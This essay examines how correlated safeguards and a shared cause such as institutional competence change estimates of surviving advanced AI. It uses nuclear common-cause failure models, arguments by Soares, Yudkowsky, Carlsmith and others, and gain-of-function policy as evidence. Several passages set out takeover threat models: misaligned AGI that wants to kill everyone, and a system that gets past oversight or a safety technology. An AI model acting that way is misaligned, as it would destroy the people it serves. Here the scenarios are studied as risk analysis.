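Two components are associated if their covariance is zero or more, but three or more may not be associated even if every pair is positively correlated. Suppose that 90 percent of the time, two safeguards work or fail like independent fair coin flips, and a third works exactly when only one of those two works. The other 10 percent of the time, a single coin flip decides whether all three work or all three fail. Each safeguard works half the time and every pair is positively correlated, but all three work together only 5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent if they were independent.

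The safeguards' successes are associated if a common cause, such as competent institutions, helps every safeguard and nothing else connects them. Each safeguard's success then depends on the common cause and on its own independent chance factors, and an increase in either never turns a success into a failure. Esary and colleagues proved that independent variables are associated, and that quantities which never fall as those variables rise are associated too.

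The claim that survival is more likely than the product of the requirements' separate probabilities is reliable only to the extent that the requirements improve together. A cause that helps some safeguards while harming others may break this condition, and some of Soares's requirements might be related in this way. For example, an assertive government could restrain a race between AI companies, which would help meet one requirement, but it could also shut down the most careful company, which would violate another.

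### A world that is competent or incompetent

A simple model can show the size of the effect. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the world is competent to handle advanced AI, and that each safeguard works with 90 percent probability if it is and 10 percent if it isn't. Once we know which kind of world we are in, the safeguards are independent. Each safeguard's overall chance of working is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has measured their real counterparts.

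The chance that three necessary safeguards all work is 72.9 percent in the competent world and 0.1 percent in the incompetent one. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two worlds gives 0.1 × 0.729 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 7.4 percent. Three independent safeguards with the same 18 percent marginals would all work only 0.6 percent of the time. The table compares the shared cause with independence for different numbers of safeguards:

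| Safeguards | All necessary: independent | All necessary: shared cause | Any one enough: independent | Any one enough: shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 9.0% | 32.8% | 27.0% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 7.4% | 44.9% | 34.4% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 5.9% | 62.9% | 46.9% |
| 10 | 0.000004% | 3.5% | 86.3% | 68.6% |
| 20 | almost 0 | 1.2% | 98.1% | 89.1% |

For ten necessary safeguards, assuming independence makes survival look about a million times less likely than it is. This happens because the calculation doesn't condition each safeguard's chance of working on the success of the earlier ones, a mistake Yudkowsky described in the multiple-stage fallacy. The first safeguard initially has an 18 percent chance of working. If it works, the probability that the world is competent rises from 10 to 50 percent, and the second safeguard's chance rises to 50 percent too. If that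 one also works, the third has an 82 percent chance. The chance that all three work is the product of these probabilities, 7.4 percent.

Failures are also informative in this model, but less so than successes, because the world was already likely to be incompetent. After one safeguard fails, the next has an 11 percent chance of working instead of 18, and after two failures the chance is about 10 percent. The shared cause therefore hurts redundant safeguards proportionately less than it helps necessary ones, but it still raises the chance that ten redundant safeguards all fail from 14 to 31 percent.

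When every safeguard is necessary, a tendency to fail together is bad news only if it also lowers the estimate of how often each one works. Suppose we learned for certain that the world was incompetent. Each safeguard's chance of working would fall from 18 to 10 percent, and three necessary safeguards would all work 0.1 percent of the time. But the safeguards would now be independent, because only our uncertainty about the world had linked them. The pessimism would come entirely from the low chances. The competence premise and the claim that failures are correlated are therefore separate claims, and they have opposite effects on the chance that all the necessary safeguards work.

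Some arrangements fall between the two extremes and need more than one safeguard to work, but not all. If survival needs at least two out of three, its chance in the model is 12.2 percent with the shared cause and 8.6 percent with independence, so correlation helps. If the odds are reversed, so that the world has a 90 percent chance of being competent and each safeguard has an 82 percent chance of working, the chance of survival is 87.8 percent with the shared cause and 91.4 percent with independence, so correlation hurts. The direction of the effect therefore depends on how good the safeguards are, unlike when the safeguards are all necessary or all redundant.

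### How engineers count shared failures

Nuclear power plants have spare pumps, valves and generators so that one breakdown doesn't leave the reactor without cooling. Engineers who estimate the risk of an accident have to ask how often a spare will fail along with the original. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. Most of the plant assessments completed in the years before had found that such failures contributed significantly to the risk of damage to the reactor core.

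The simplest way to include them is the beta factor, written β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its twin. If each of two pumps fails with probability Q when the plant needs it, a shared cause accounts for βQ and each pump's own faults account for the remaining (1 − β)Q. Treating the shared and separate faults as independent, and ignoring the tiny overlap between them, gives

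P(both pumps fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

For a rough first estimate, the IAEA suggested a β of 0.1, meaning that a tenth of each pump's failures come from shared causes. It called this value "presumably conservative", meaning that it probably overstates the danger. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in every 1,000 demands. If the failures were independent, both would fail once in a million demands. With a β of 0.1, shared causes make both fail once in 10,000 demands, and separate faults add less than 1 in a million. Both pumps therefore fail about a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

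A reactor that needed both pumps would benefit slightly from the shared cause. Both pumps would work 99.800 percent of the time if they were independent and 99.810 percent with the shared cause, because some of their failures would overlap. The competence model shows the same pattern, but with the sizes of the effects reversed. Independent double failures of the pumps are so rare that even a small shared cause accounts for most double failures. The safeguards in the competence model are so unreliable that two of them would fail together 67 percent of the time even if they were independent, and the shared cause raises this only to 73 percent.

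Engineers now have better estimates than the rough β of 0.1. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods most used in risk assessments of commercial plants. One of them, the alpha factor model, uses recorded failure events to estimate the share that disable exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, about 1.07 percent of failure events disable two pumps. Since each such event counts as a failure of both, this is equivalent to a β of about 2 percent in a pair. Pumps that each fail once in 1,000 demands would then fail together about once in 45,000, or about 22 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

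The share depends on the cause. For the same pumps, Ma and colleagues give about 3.5 percent for environmental causes, such as debris and extreme temperatures, and 1.5 percent for faults in design or construction. They also report that common-cause events fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. This makes the plants' shared causes harder to estimate, because each new update includes fewer events.

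Using different kinds of equipment helps only against causes that the different kinds don't share. Analysts usually treat fully diverse components as immune to common-cause failure, although the IAEA warned them to check for identical parts inside otherwise different machines. Its guide also describes an assessment of the Surry nuclear plant in the United States, where the backup system for feeding water to the steam generators had three lines, two with pumps driven by electric motors and one with a pump driven by a steam turbine. The analysts found that steam could still get into all three lines and stop the pumps from moving water. They added this mechanism to their model as a separate event, which the IAEA recommends whenever analysts can identify the specific cause. Carlsmith's advice on forecasting, to make a candidate's skill a premise if it drives every stage, follows the same principle.

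### Soares's minimum for survival

The beta factor sets a minimum on the chance of total failure. In the example with a β of 0.1, that chance stays at about 1 in 10,000 whether there are three pumps or ten. The minimum exists because the calculation assumes that every shared cause disables all the pumps. In the competence model, each safeguard has a 10 percent chance of working even in an incompetent world, so adding safeguards keeps lowering the risk. Ten safeguards would all fail 31 percent of the time, and twenty would all fail 11 percent of the time.

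Soares wrote that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. In the model, the chance that he is wrong is 10 percent, but survival falls to 9 percent with two necessary safeguards, 1.2 percent with twenty and about 0.05 percent with fifty. Even a competent world fails at one safeguard in ten, so each additional safeguard that must work removes a tenth of the remaining futures in which competence would have saved us.

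His claim holds only if competence makes each success nearly certain. The next table keeps the 10 percent chance of a competent world and varies how reliably such a world makes each necessary safeguard work:

| Chance per safeguard in a competent world | 3 safeguards | 10 safeguards | 20 safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.4% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 8.7% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 99% | 9.8% | 9.0% | 8.2% |
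| 100% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A competent world would have to meet each of the sixteen requirements on Soares's list with a probability of about 99.3 percent to keep survival at 9 percent. Some institutions reach that reliability on work they have done many times. It is much less plausible for a first attempt to align an AGI under time pressure, and Soares doesn't argue for it. His claim therefore makes survival look more likely than his premises allow. If competent people would still often fail at problems this hard, a long list of requirements can make survival much less likely than the existence of a competent world.

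The model is crude in allowing only two kinds of world, but his minimum also disappears if competence comes in degrees. Suppose that competence is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each safeguard works with a probability equal to the world's competence. Each safeguard then has a 50 percent chance of working overall, and the chance that n necessary safeguards all work is 1/(n + 1), the average of the nth power of competence over that range. That chance is 25 percent for three safeguards, 9 percent for ten and 5 percent for twenty. Survival falls towards zero as the list grows, but far more slowly than under independence, where ten safeguards at 50 percent each would give 0.1 percent. Each extra requirement matters less than the one before, because a world that has met the earlier ones is probably very competent.

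In both models, the estimate of survival also depends heavily on the estimate of competence. In the two-world model, survival with three or more necessary safeguards is almost proportional to the probability that the world is competent. Doubling that probability to 20 percent raises survival from 7.4 to 14.7 percent with three safeguards, and from 3.5 to 7.0 percent with ten. An optimistic estimate of 50 percent gives 36 percent survival with three safeguards and 17 percent with ten.

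Soares also had some hope left because his whole picture might be wrong, or humanity might get through against the odds. The first possibility sets a minimum on the chance of survival, because adding requirements to his list makes no difference in futures where the list doesn't apply. If there were a 5 percent chance that his picture was wrong, and humanity survived in half of those futures, the chance of survival would be at least 2.5 percent however many requirements he added.

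One could also defend his claim by defining a competent humanity as one that would meet every requirement on the list. Survival would then be at least as likely as competence, but only because competence would be sufficient for survival by definition. The probability of competence would no longer stay fixed as the list grew, because a competent humanity would have to meet each new requirement too.

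## Which safeguards are all needed and which can replace each other

A common cause of failure makes survival more likely when every safeguard is necessary and less likely when any one of them is enough. Soares's list falls between these two cases, because he concedes that a good enough technical solution might make up for failures elsewhere.

If a technical solution could save humanity by itself, as he concedes, the chance of survival is at least the chance of finding one, however long the rest of the list is. Anyone who accepts this and still puts doom above 90 percent must give such a solution less than a 10 percent chance.

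A figure that low may be reasonable, because the solution would have to be exceptionally good. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that pressure to deploy first might keep companies from implementing a solution properly even if they had one, and that a company that slows down for safety may fall behind less careful competitors. The solution would therefore need to have almost no safety tax, which is the money, time or performance given up to make an AI system safe. If the tax were high, a company in a hurry would have a reason to skip the solution, and humanity would still need careful companies and capable governments.

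### Pillars that partly replace each other

Alex Lintz (2022), in *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe*, worked out a version of this trade-off after a conversation with Soares. His pillars are technical alignment research, safety-conscious deployment decisions, and coordination between the organisations that could deploy AGI. He assumes that deploying a misaligned AGI would almost certainly kill everyone, so the pillars concern only how to avoid deploying one.

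To illustrate how the pillars combine, Lintz imagines that humanity needs 100 points in total. It could get about 33 from each pillar, or 90 from one and 5 from each of the others. The pillars can replace one another beyond a small minimum, but humanity generally needs at least a little progress on each, because even an inexpensive and simple alignment technique does no good until the leading developers adopt it.

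Lintz expects progress on the pillars to be correlated, partly because a more competent world would do better on all of them. In his example of a more direct connection, researchers find a foolproof way to read an AGI's mind, which earns 60 points on the technical pillar. Good deployment decisions then become easy, because anyone can see whether a system is aligned, and just spreading the technique might earn another 60 points. In the model of a competent or incompetent world, the safeguards became independent once we knew which world we were in. Here they would remain correlated even then, since success on one pillar helps bring about success on another.

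Lintz warns against giving each pillar a 10 percent chance and multiplying to get 0.1 percent. If each pillar has a 10 percent chance of strong success, the chance that all three succeed strongly could be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent, and the chance that at least one does could be as high as 30 percent. Lintz defines a strong success as one that largely removes the need for the other pillars, so the chance of at least one strong success is closer to what his model requires.

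The points are only an aid to intuition. Lintz asks whether "50 percent success" on a pillar means anything, and suspects that the model might break down under scrutiny because the pillars affect each other so much. One of his scenarios also casts doubt on how far the pillars can replace the technical work. The American and Chinese governments both take the danger seriously and refuse to deploy AGI, although they reach no real agreement and hardly anyone works on the right technical problem. The stalemate lasts 50 years, until researchers create digital copies of human minds, which then solve alignment. Careful deployment decisions save humanity here by delaying AGI, but alignment still has to be solved.

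### An alignment breakthrough or a coordination breakthrough

Bensinger set out MIRI's case as premises and a conclusion, in answer to a question from the philosopher David Chalmers. He starts with three strong defaults for AGI that can do science as well as people can: systems that don't value human survival will want to kill everyone if they can, systems won't value human survival without an alignment breakthrough, and developers will soon make some of these systems capable enough to succeed. An alignment breakthrough could overturn any of these defaults, and a breakthrough in global coordination could overturn the last. Bensinger argues that neither breakthrough is likely before AGI arrives, and that ruin is therefore very likely.

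In this version, either breakthrough would be enough to prevent ruin, so the argument for ruin requires that neither happens. Correlation between them therefore makes ruin more likely, whereas in Soares's version it made survival more likely. Suppose the two breakthroughs are equally likely and Bensinger's argument requires a 90 percent chance that neither happens. Each can then have at most about a 5 percent chance if they are independent, but up to 10 percent if they always occur together. So a reader who accepts that governments and alignment researchers tend to fail for the same reasons can be somewhat more hopeful about each and still accept the premise.

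The premise doesn't imply that either breakthrough would be enough. Bensinger notes that it is stronger than his conclusion requires, since a breakthrough might happen and still fall short. He explains this in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, a reply to people who thought his pessimism was mainly about society. A panic might lead governments to ban some AI work, which could delay superintelligence by 5 years, or 20 if things went amazingly well. If superintelligence came in 2055 instead of 2035, he would still very much expect catastrophe, because people would still have to align powerful systems and use them safely. "Adequate strategies are conjunctive," he writes, so he needs no special theory of politics to predict that humanity won't carry one out.

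He also argues that coordination itself can fail at many points. He assumes, for example, that if fifty large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would. Even if each company had a 95 percent chance of holding back and decided independently, all fifty would hold back only about 8 percent of the time. But the assumption is weaker than it looks because their decisions may not be independent. An enforced law or a widely shared fear could restrain all fifty at once, and then the number of companies would matter much less.

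Pessimists disagree with optimists, and to some extent with one another, about how much a delay would help. Commenting on Carlsmith's report, Soares said that most of his hope for survival came from the possibility of having more time than he expected. He would have given much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070. Bensinger expects little from 20 extra years, while Soares expected a good deal from roughly half a century. Their views are compatible, but they imply that enough time can replace some of the other requirements. Bensinger calls uncertainty about society's response one of the largest reasons he still has hope. He thinks uncertainty about how hard alignment is may be an even larger one, because no amount of failed work can rule out a brilliant new approach.

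### Routes that each suffice

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) treats the four layers of protection that Grossi discusses as routes to survival. It calls them a technical plateau (the science proves too hard), a cultural plateau (humanity bans the research), alignment (the systems' own goals keep them from destroying humanity) and oversight (people detect and disable the dangerous systems).

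The philosophers estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each route fails. To show how much the answer varies, they invent several readers with different opinions. In the table, the chance of each route assumes that the routes to its left have failed:

| Reader | Technical plateau | Ban on research | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
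| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The paper also describes a hesitant pessimist who gives each route a 5 to 25 percent chance of success. It calculates the resulting risk as roughly 24 to 81 percent, but the lower figure should be about 32 percent, which is 0.75 to the fourth power.

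Cappelen and colleagues conclude from this that the risk is at least 5 percent. To keep it down to 5 percent, someone who thinks there is an 80 percent chance of one plateau or the other must be 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight would work if neither plateau happened. But their pessimist, who gives each route only a one in ten chance, arrives at a risk well below the estimates of Soares and Yudkowsky. A 90 percent risk with four equally promising routes would mean giving each about a 2.6 percent chance after the earlier ones had failed.

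Their outcome also differs from doom as defined here. It includes near-extinction and cases in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, but not a future in which AI holds political power while people keep much of their personal freedom. Their technical plateau must rule out destruction by terrorists using AI as well as by misaligned systems. They also consider a period of a few thousand years, so their figures don't translate directly into a probability of doom this century.

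The paper's introduction warns that our prospects depend on whether the layers' weaknesses are independent, and its calculation accounts for this by conditioning each route's chance of success on the failure of the earlier ones. But the paper doesn't explain how much a failure should reduce confidence in the next route when it gives its example figures. In the competence model, four routes with an 18 percent chance of success each would all fail 59 percent of the time. A reader who kept using 18 percent after each failure would put the chance that all four fail at only 45 percent.

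Something similar may apply to the figures for alignment and oversight. Cappelen and colleagues initially call the challenges to the four routes structurally independent, but later acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Limits on the reliability of safety methods affect both, and an AI system in strategic conflict with humanity is also harder to control. The believer in alignment gives oversight a 40 percent chance after alignment has failed. If that chance should instead be 10 percent, the risk rises from 21.6 to 32.4 percent.

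Work on one route can also make another less likely to succeed. The philosophers imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Without a disaster, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They suggest that some safety work should aim to turn accidents into support for a ban. The scenario assumes that the accident would have led to a ban had it happened, which Soares doubts and Carlsmith finds quite plausible.

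A single route can also consist of many necessary steps. A ban or a system of oversight must keep working for thousands of years, a timescale that Cappelen and colleagues stress again in their replies to critics. They expect new abilities to develop faster than safety methods from time to time, and think enough such periods would add up to a high chance of destruction. For example, if oversight had a 1 percent chance of failing fatally in each decade, it would last 3,000 years only about 5 percent of the time. But a constant 1 percent assumes that people learn nothing from centuries of practice, so this calculation is as doubtful as Harms's example about surviving each year of a century.

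Whether survival looks like one lucky break or a long series of successes thus depends partly on what the author lists. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, divide the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five pathways, according to whether anyone intends the killing and, if so, whether states, institutions, individuals or AI itself intends it. They correctly say it is tautological that humanity must prevent all five, but it doesn't follow that humanity needs five safeguards, since a permanent ban on powerful AI might block every pathway at once.

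### Surviving with requirements unmet

Carlsmith's objection to Soares, that the chance of needing every condition is below 100 percent, becomes more important as the list grows. A longer list makes humanity more likely to miss at least one condition, and also more likely to miss exactly one. If the sixteen conditions were independent and humanity met each with 90 percent probability, it would meet all sixteen 19 percent of the time and exactly fifteen 33 percent of the time. If humanity survived half of the cases in which it missed only one, its chance of survival would rise to about 35 percent.

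The competence model is less encouraging. Near misses occur almost entirely in its competent worlds, so surviving half of them raises the total probability of survival only from 1.9 to 3.5 percent. An incompetent world typically fails at fourteen or fifteen of the sixteen safeguards, so forgiving one or two failures would not save it. If the competence premise is right, survival depends on whether humanity could withstand the failure of most of the safeguards.

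Holden Karnofsky argued in *Success without dignity* (2023) that humanity would have a nontrivial chance of avoiding a takeover even if the communities and research fields concerned with misaligned AI hardly grew in size or influence. The title answers Yudkowsky, who had suggested that people who saw no realistic hope of survival should help humanity "die with dignity". Karnofsky's earlier stories of success relied on a leading AI company and an organisation for standards and monitoring both making many good choices, but he now argued that there was hope without them.

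A commenter on *Success without dignity* objected that society isn't getting better at fixing the problems its inventions create, citing social media, processed food and online dating. These examples support the premise that institutions handle new problems badly, but Karnofsky's argument depends partly on luck, because alignment might turn out to be easy enough that a poorly prepared world survives. If such a world survives 15 percent of the time, and better-prepared worlds do at least as well, the probability of catastrophe can't exceed 85 percent, however bad our institutions are. Karnofsky calls the chance of survival "nontrivial" without giving a number, so his argument weakens estimates above 90 percent but doesn't rule them out.

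It is also unclear what someone means by giving a 70 percent probability to "we need all three conditions". Carlsmith pointed out that a person who gives humanity some chance of surviving without them seems to have already denied the claim. He suggested treating the 70 percent as a prediction about one's own opinion, such as the chance that further thought would convince one that doom is nearly certain unless all three hold. It is simpler to estimate how likely humanity is to survive with some of the conditions unmet and include that in the total chance of survival, because then nobody has to decide whether a condition is strictly necessary.

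### A case between the extremes

The arrangement implied by Soares's concession and the idea of a ban can be put into the competence model. Suppose humanity survives if technical work succeeds, or if governance and company care both succeed, perhaps because governments ban dangerous systems and companies comply. Each of the three safeguards has an overall 18 percent chance of working. If they are independent, the chance of survival is

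0.18 + 0.82 × (0.18 × 0.18) = 20.7 percent

With the shared cause, humanity survives 98.1 percent of the time in the competent world and 10.9 percent of the time in the incompetent one. Weighting these by the chance of each world gives

0.1 × 0.981 + 0.9 × 0.109 = 19.6 percent

The shared cause has two effects that nearly cancel. It raises the chance that governance and company care both succeed from 3.2 percent under independence to 9.0 percent. But when both succeed, technical work has usually succeeded too, so the chance that governance and company care alone save humanity falls from 2.7 percent to 1.6 percent.

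Other arrangements of the same three safeguards give very different results:

| Humanity survives if | Independent | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All three work | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Technical work succeeds, and so does governance or company care | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Any two work | 8.6% | 12.2% |
| Technical work succeeds, or governance and company care both do | 20.7% | 19.6% |
| Any one works | 44.9% | 34.4% |

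The most forgiving arrangement makes survival about 77 times as likely as the strictest one when the safeguards are independent, but less than 5 times as likely with the shared cause. If the safeguards always succeeded or failed together, the chance of survival would be 18 percent in every row, regardless of which safeguards were necessary. Someone who believes that incompetence explains nearly every failure should care less about the structure of the argument and more about the probability of competence.

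But a single cause may not affect all three safeguards. Carlsmith thought that how easy alignment is has little to do with how soon AGI arrives or how well society responds, since human competence can't change how hard the problem is. Competence does affect how well people work on it, so technical success depends on both difficulty and competence. In the extreme case, technical work would have its 18 percent chance regardless of competence, while governance and company care shared a cause. The fourth arrangement in the table would then give a 25.4 percent chance of survival, more than in either column, because the shared cause would make governance and company care more likely to succeed together without tying their success to that of technical work.

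### Conditions with no substitute

Pessimists reply that some conditions can't be replaced by others. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that developers must align a dangerously capable system on the first critical try, because a failure at that level would kill everyone. Redundant safeguards protect people only if one still works after another has failed, and a failed first critical try would disable the rest. On this view, the second row of the table is closer to the truth than the fourth, because technical work must succeed, and good governance or careful companies can only make success more likely by giving researchers more time.

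Only a lasting ban would let humanity avoid the critical try. Bensinger imagines a ban of at most 20 years, after which humanity would still face the try. Cappelen and colleagues count a ban as a separate route because they require it to last for thousands of years. They don't think this would be easy, because every country and company would have to give up the benefits of more advanced AI.

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith doubted that there would be a single critical moment and called the idea of a big red deployment button misleading. He expected developers to learn from limited releases, extend a system's influence gradually and withdraw it when they saw problems. Any of these steps might be fatal, but the work already done would make that less likely. If there were twenty such steps, a 90 percent chance of doom would mean about an 11 percent chance of disaster at each, even after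 all the earlier ones had gone well. Soares expects jumps in a system's abilities, and he could accept a figure like that for a few steps where they happen.

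## The premise that institutions are generally incompetent

In the model where the world is either competent or incompetent, the chance of survival was almost proportional to the chance that the world is competent. Evidence about competence therefore matters more to this dispute than the exact number of safeguards listed.

The competence premise is a forecast that when people build the first dangerous AI systems, the governments, companies and researchers responsible will usually fail at the tasks on which survival depends, and for shared reasons. Past failures support this forecast only if the tasks involved resemble those AI tasks in a relevant way. People who hold the premise disagree about which resemblance matters. Some think institutions are bad at everything, some think they are bad where incentives are poor, and others think they are bad at handling rare and unprecedented dangers.

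### Three versions of the premise

Soares often writes as though he held the broad version. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he predicted that the last years before AGI would resemble *Catch-22*, a novel about an army full of fumbling and absurd rules, more than *Saving Private Ryan*, a film about soldiers who dutifully carry out their mission. Taken literally, the broad version is false. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, after a campaign in which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War. Airlines carry billions of passengers a year with very few fatal crashes. A defensible version of the premise has to specify where institutions fail.

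Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about how to guess where society will or won't be effective at pursuing widely shared goals. He sorts the causes of failure into three groups. In the first, the people who make a decision would gain little, or would lose, by doing what others need. In the second, decision-makers can't get the reliable information they need to tell good work from bad, so they can't reward it. The third, to which he gives the most weight, is bad equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. When several equilibria are possible, people can get stuck in one that is worse for everybody than another.

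Suppose two AI companies can each race or take care. If both take care, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. A company that races alone gets 2.5 and its careful rival gets 0. Both taking care is an equilibrium, because switching to racing would lower a company's payoff from 3 to 2.5. Both racing is also an equilibrium, because a company that slowed down alone would fall from 2 to 0. Two companies that are both racing need only a credible promise from each other to stop. If the payoff for racing alone were 4, both taking care would no longer be an equilibrium, and a promise without enforcement would not hold.

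The other two causes also apply to AI. A company that causes a global disaster bears only a small part of the loss, and managers may be unable to tell a real alignment solution from a fake one, one of the worries Soares lists.

Applying the incentive version requires judging from outside that an institution is failing, and that judgement can be wrong. One of Yudkowsky's main examples was the Bank of Japan, which he thought had kept money too tight for years at great cost to the country, while its officials had little to gain by changing course. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, disputed his account of Japan's economy and argued that the mistake undermines one of the book's key points. The theory of incentives could still be right even if Barnett is correct about Japan, but his objection should lower a reader's confidence in outsiders' quick verdicts of incompetence.

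The novelty version depends on how institutions learn. Flying is safe partly because investigators study each crash and airlines then change their practice. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a LessWrong essay, observes that a complex system works in only a few of its possible states, and asks whether some powerful mechanism keeps civilisation within the narrow range in which it survives. Its writer thinks feedback is generally too loose to do this where the danger is existential. A reader replied that by this logic mosquitoes, also complex systems, should be very easy to wipe out, and pointed to people's abilities to rebuild, adapt and coordinate. But nobody can learn from human extinction by going through it. Cognitive biases may make things worse. *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, an excerpt cut from the 2018 draft of a research agenda, surveys biases that its writer expects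 to impair judgements of AI risk, chosen from those that had held up when psychologists repeated the experiments.

### Competent enough to build it

Building superintelligence takes a great deal of competence. Companies must design and make extremely complicated chips, build huge data centres and coordinate large teams of researchers. If institutions were generally incompetent, they should fail at this too, and nobody would have to worry about controlling the result. This objection succeeds against the broad version of the premise, which implies that institutions fail at everything.

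Someone who holds the incentive version can reply that companies have stronger incentives to build AGI than to control it. A company earns money from a more capable system and finds out quickly whether the system works. An AI takeover would harm everybody, and it would come too late for the company to learn from it. The same skilled people could therefore succeed at building AGI and fail at controlling it.

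The reply narrows the premise. Customers also pay for systems that follow instructions, so poor incentives predict neglect only of the alignment failures that stay hidden until a system is powerful enough to act on them. How much of the alignment problem is hidden in this way is a technical question that evidence about governments or companies can't answer. As a shared cause of failure, poor incentives would also be much easier to fix than a general lack of ability, because legal liability or frightened investors could change what is profitable.

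### Soares's bet about gain-of-function research

Soares's main evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2022 he complained that the US federal government had responded by banning private tests, confiscating protective equipment that states had bought and warning citizens not to use such equipment. This summary is harsh but has a basis in fact. In February 2020 laboratories needed an emergency authorisation before they could use their own tests, while the government's kits were faulty, and the surgeon general urged the public to stop buying masks. Regulators relaxed the rule on tests at the end of that month, and health officials recommended face coverings in early April. These corrections took weeks, which is quick for a government, but the virus was doubling every few days. If Yudkowsky is right about the first critical try, there would be no time for correction.

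Soares also made a testable prediction in 2021, when he called the pandemic a 10-trillion-dollar warning shot and asked whether society would now deal with biological risks. His bet was "lol no. Not even close." He expected that nobody would put a conclusive, worldwide stop to gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous or more contagious, or build and maintain the machinery for developing and delivering vaccines quickly.

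He then argued that a civilisation that can't ban gain-of-function research is unlikely to coordinate to make AI safe, because the ban should be easier. In his view the research has very dubious benefits and huge risks, and its defenders are a handful of academics, while AI brings large and visible benefits and is defended by businesses with enormous amounts of money to gain. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling.

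For about four years, events clearly favored Soares's view. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against this research, recalls that not much happened in the United States after COVID until the Biden administration issued a policy in 2024. He thought the policy weak, but it was never tested. The Congressional Research Service reports in *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* that research institutions had prepared for the policy to take effect on 6 May 2025, and that President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May to revise or replace it.

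In the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), Trump set out to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and wherever oversight is inadequate. He also told officials to suspend federally funded research of this kind in the United States until a new policy was ready. They had 120 days to write one, until early September 2025, but the policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

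The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The seven include making an agent spread more easily, changing which species it can infect and making it resistant to treatment. Researchers whose work could have such an outcome can get federal money only after an independent board has reviewed the project. Those who fail to recognise and report forbidden work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. In the National Institutes of Health's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director described the policy as the first explicit prohibition.

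Soares's prediction still holds on the terms he set. The ban covers only federal money, and its drafters concede in a footnote that stopping all such research by American organisations would take further legislation. They asked a working group to look at privately funded research, and they only encourage other countries to stop. But Soares also predicted that civilisation would completely squander its warning shots, and a funding ban with penalties doesn't fit that.

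The way the government arrived at the ban gives some support to his low opinion of the government. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules harder to understand. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy defines the forbidden research so broadly that it will impede the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, had already made a similar complaint about the 2025 order in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, which called some of the order's measures promising but saw a threat to research that protects Americans.

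The order also gave officials 90 days to revise the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen. Eleven days before a new screening standard took effect in October 2026, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had still not appeared. On 13 November, NIH issued guidance for the researchers it funds. According to a notice from Harvard Medical School, they have until July 2027, more than two years after the order, to start buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that comply.

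The ban removes some of the support for Soares's argument but gives optimists little. A complete failure to restrict gain-of-function research would have been strong evidence about AI, because a world that could not restrain a few academics would be very unlikely to restrain a large industry. Partial success with the academics is only weak evidence that anyone will succeed in the harder case of the industry. The pandemic was also an unclear warning about laboratories, because scientists still dispute whether research had anything to do with its origin. If an AI system escaped and did great damage, the cause might be less disputed.

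### Vaccines and nuclear accidents

The pandemic also produced one of the best recent examples of institutional competence. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and by December British and American regulators had authorised vaccines. Vaccines had usually taken years to develop, and even the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, one of the fastest until then, took about four. Governments had changed the incentives by paying companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The example is strong evidence against the broad version of the premise, but it fits the incentive version well.

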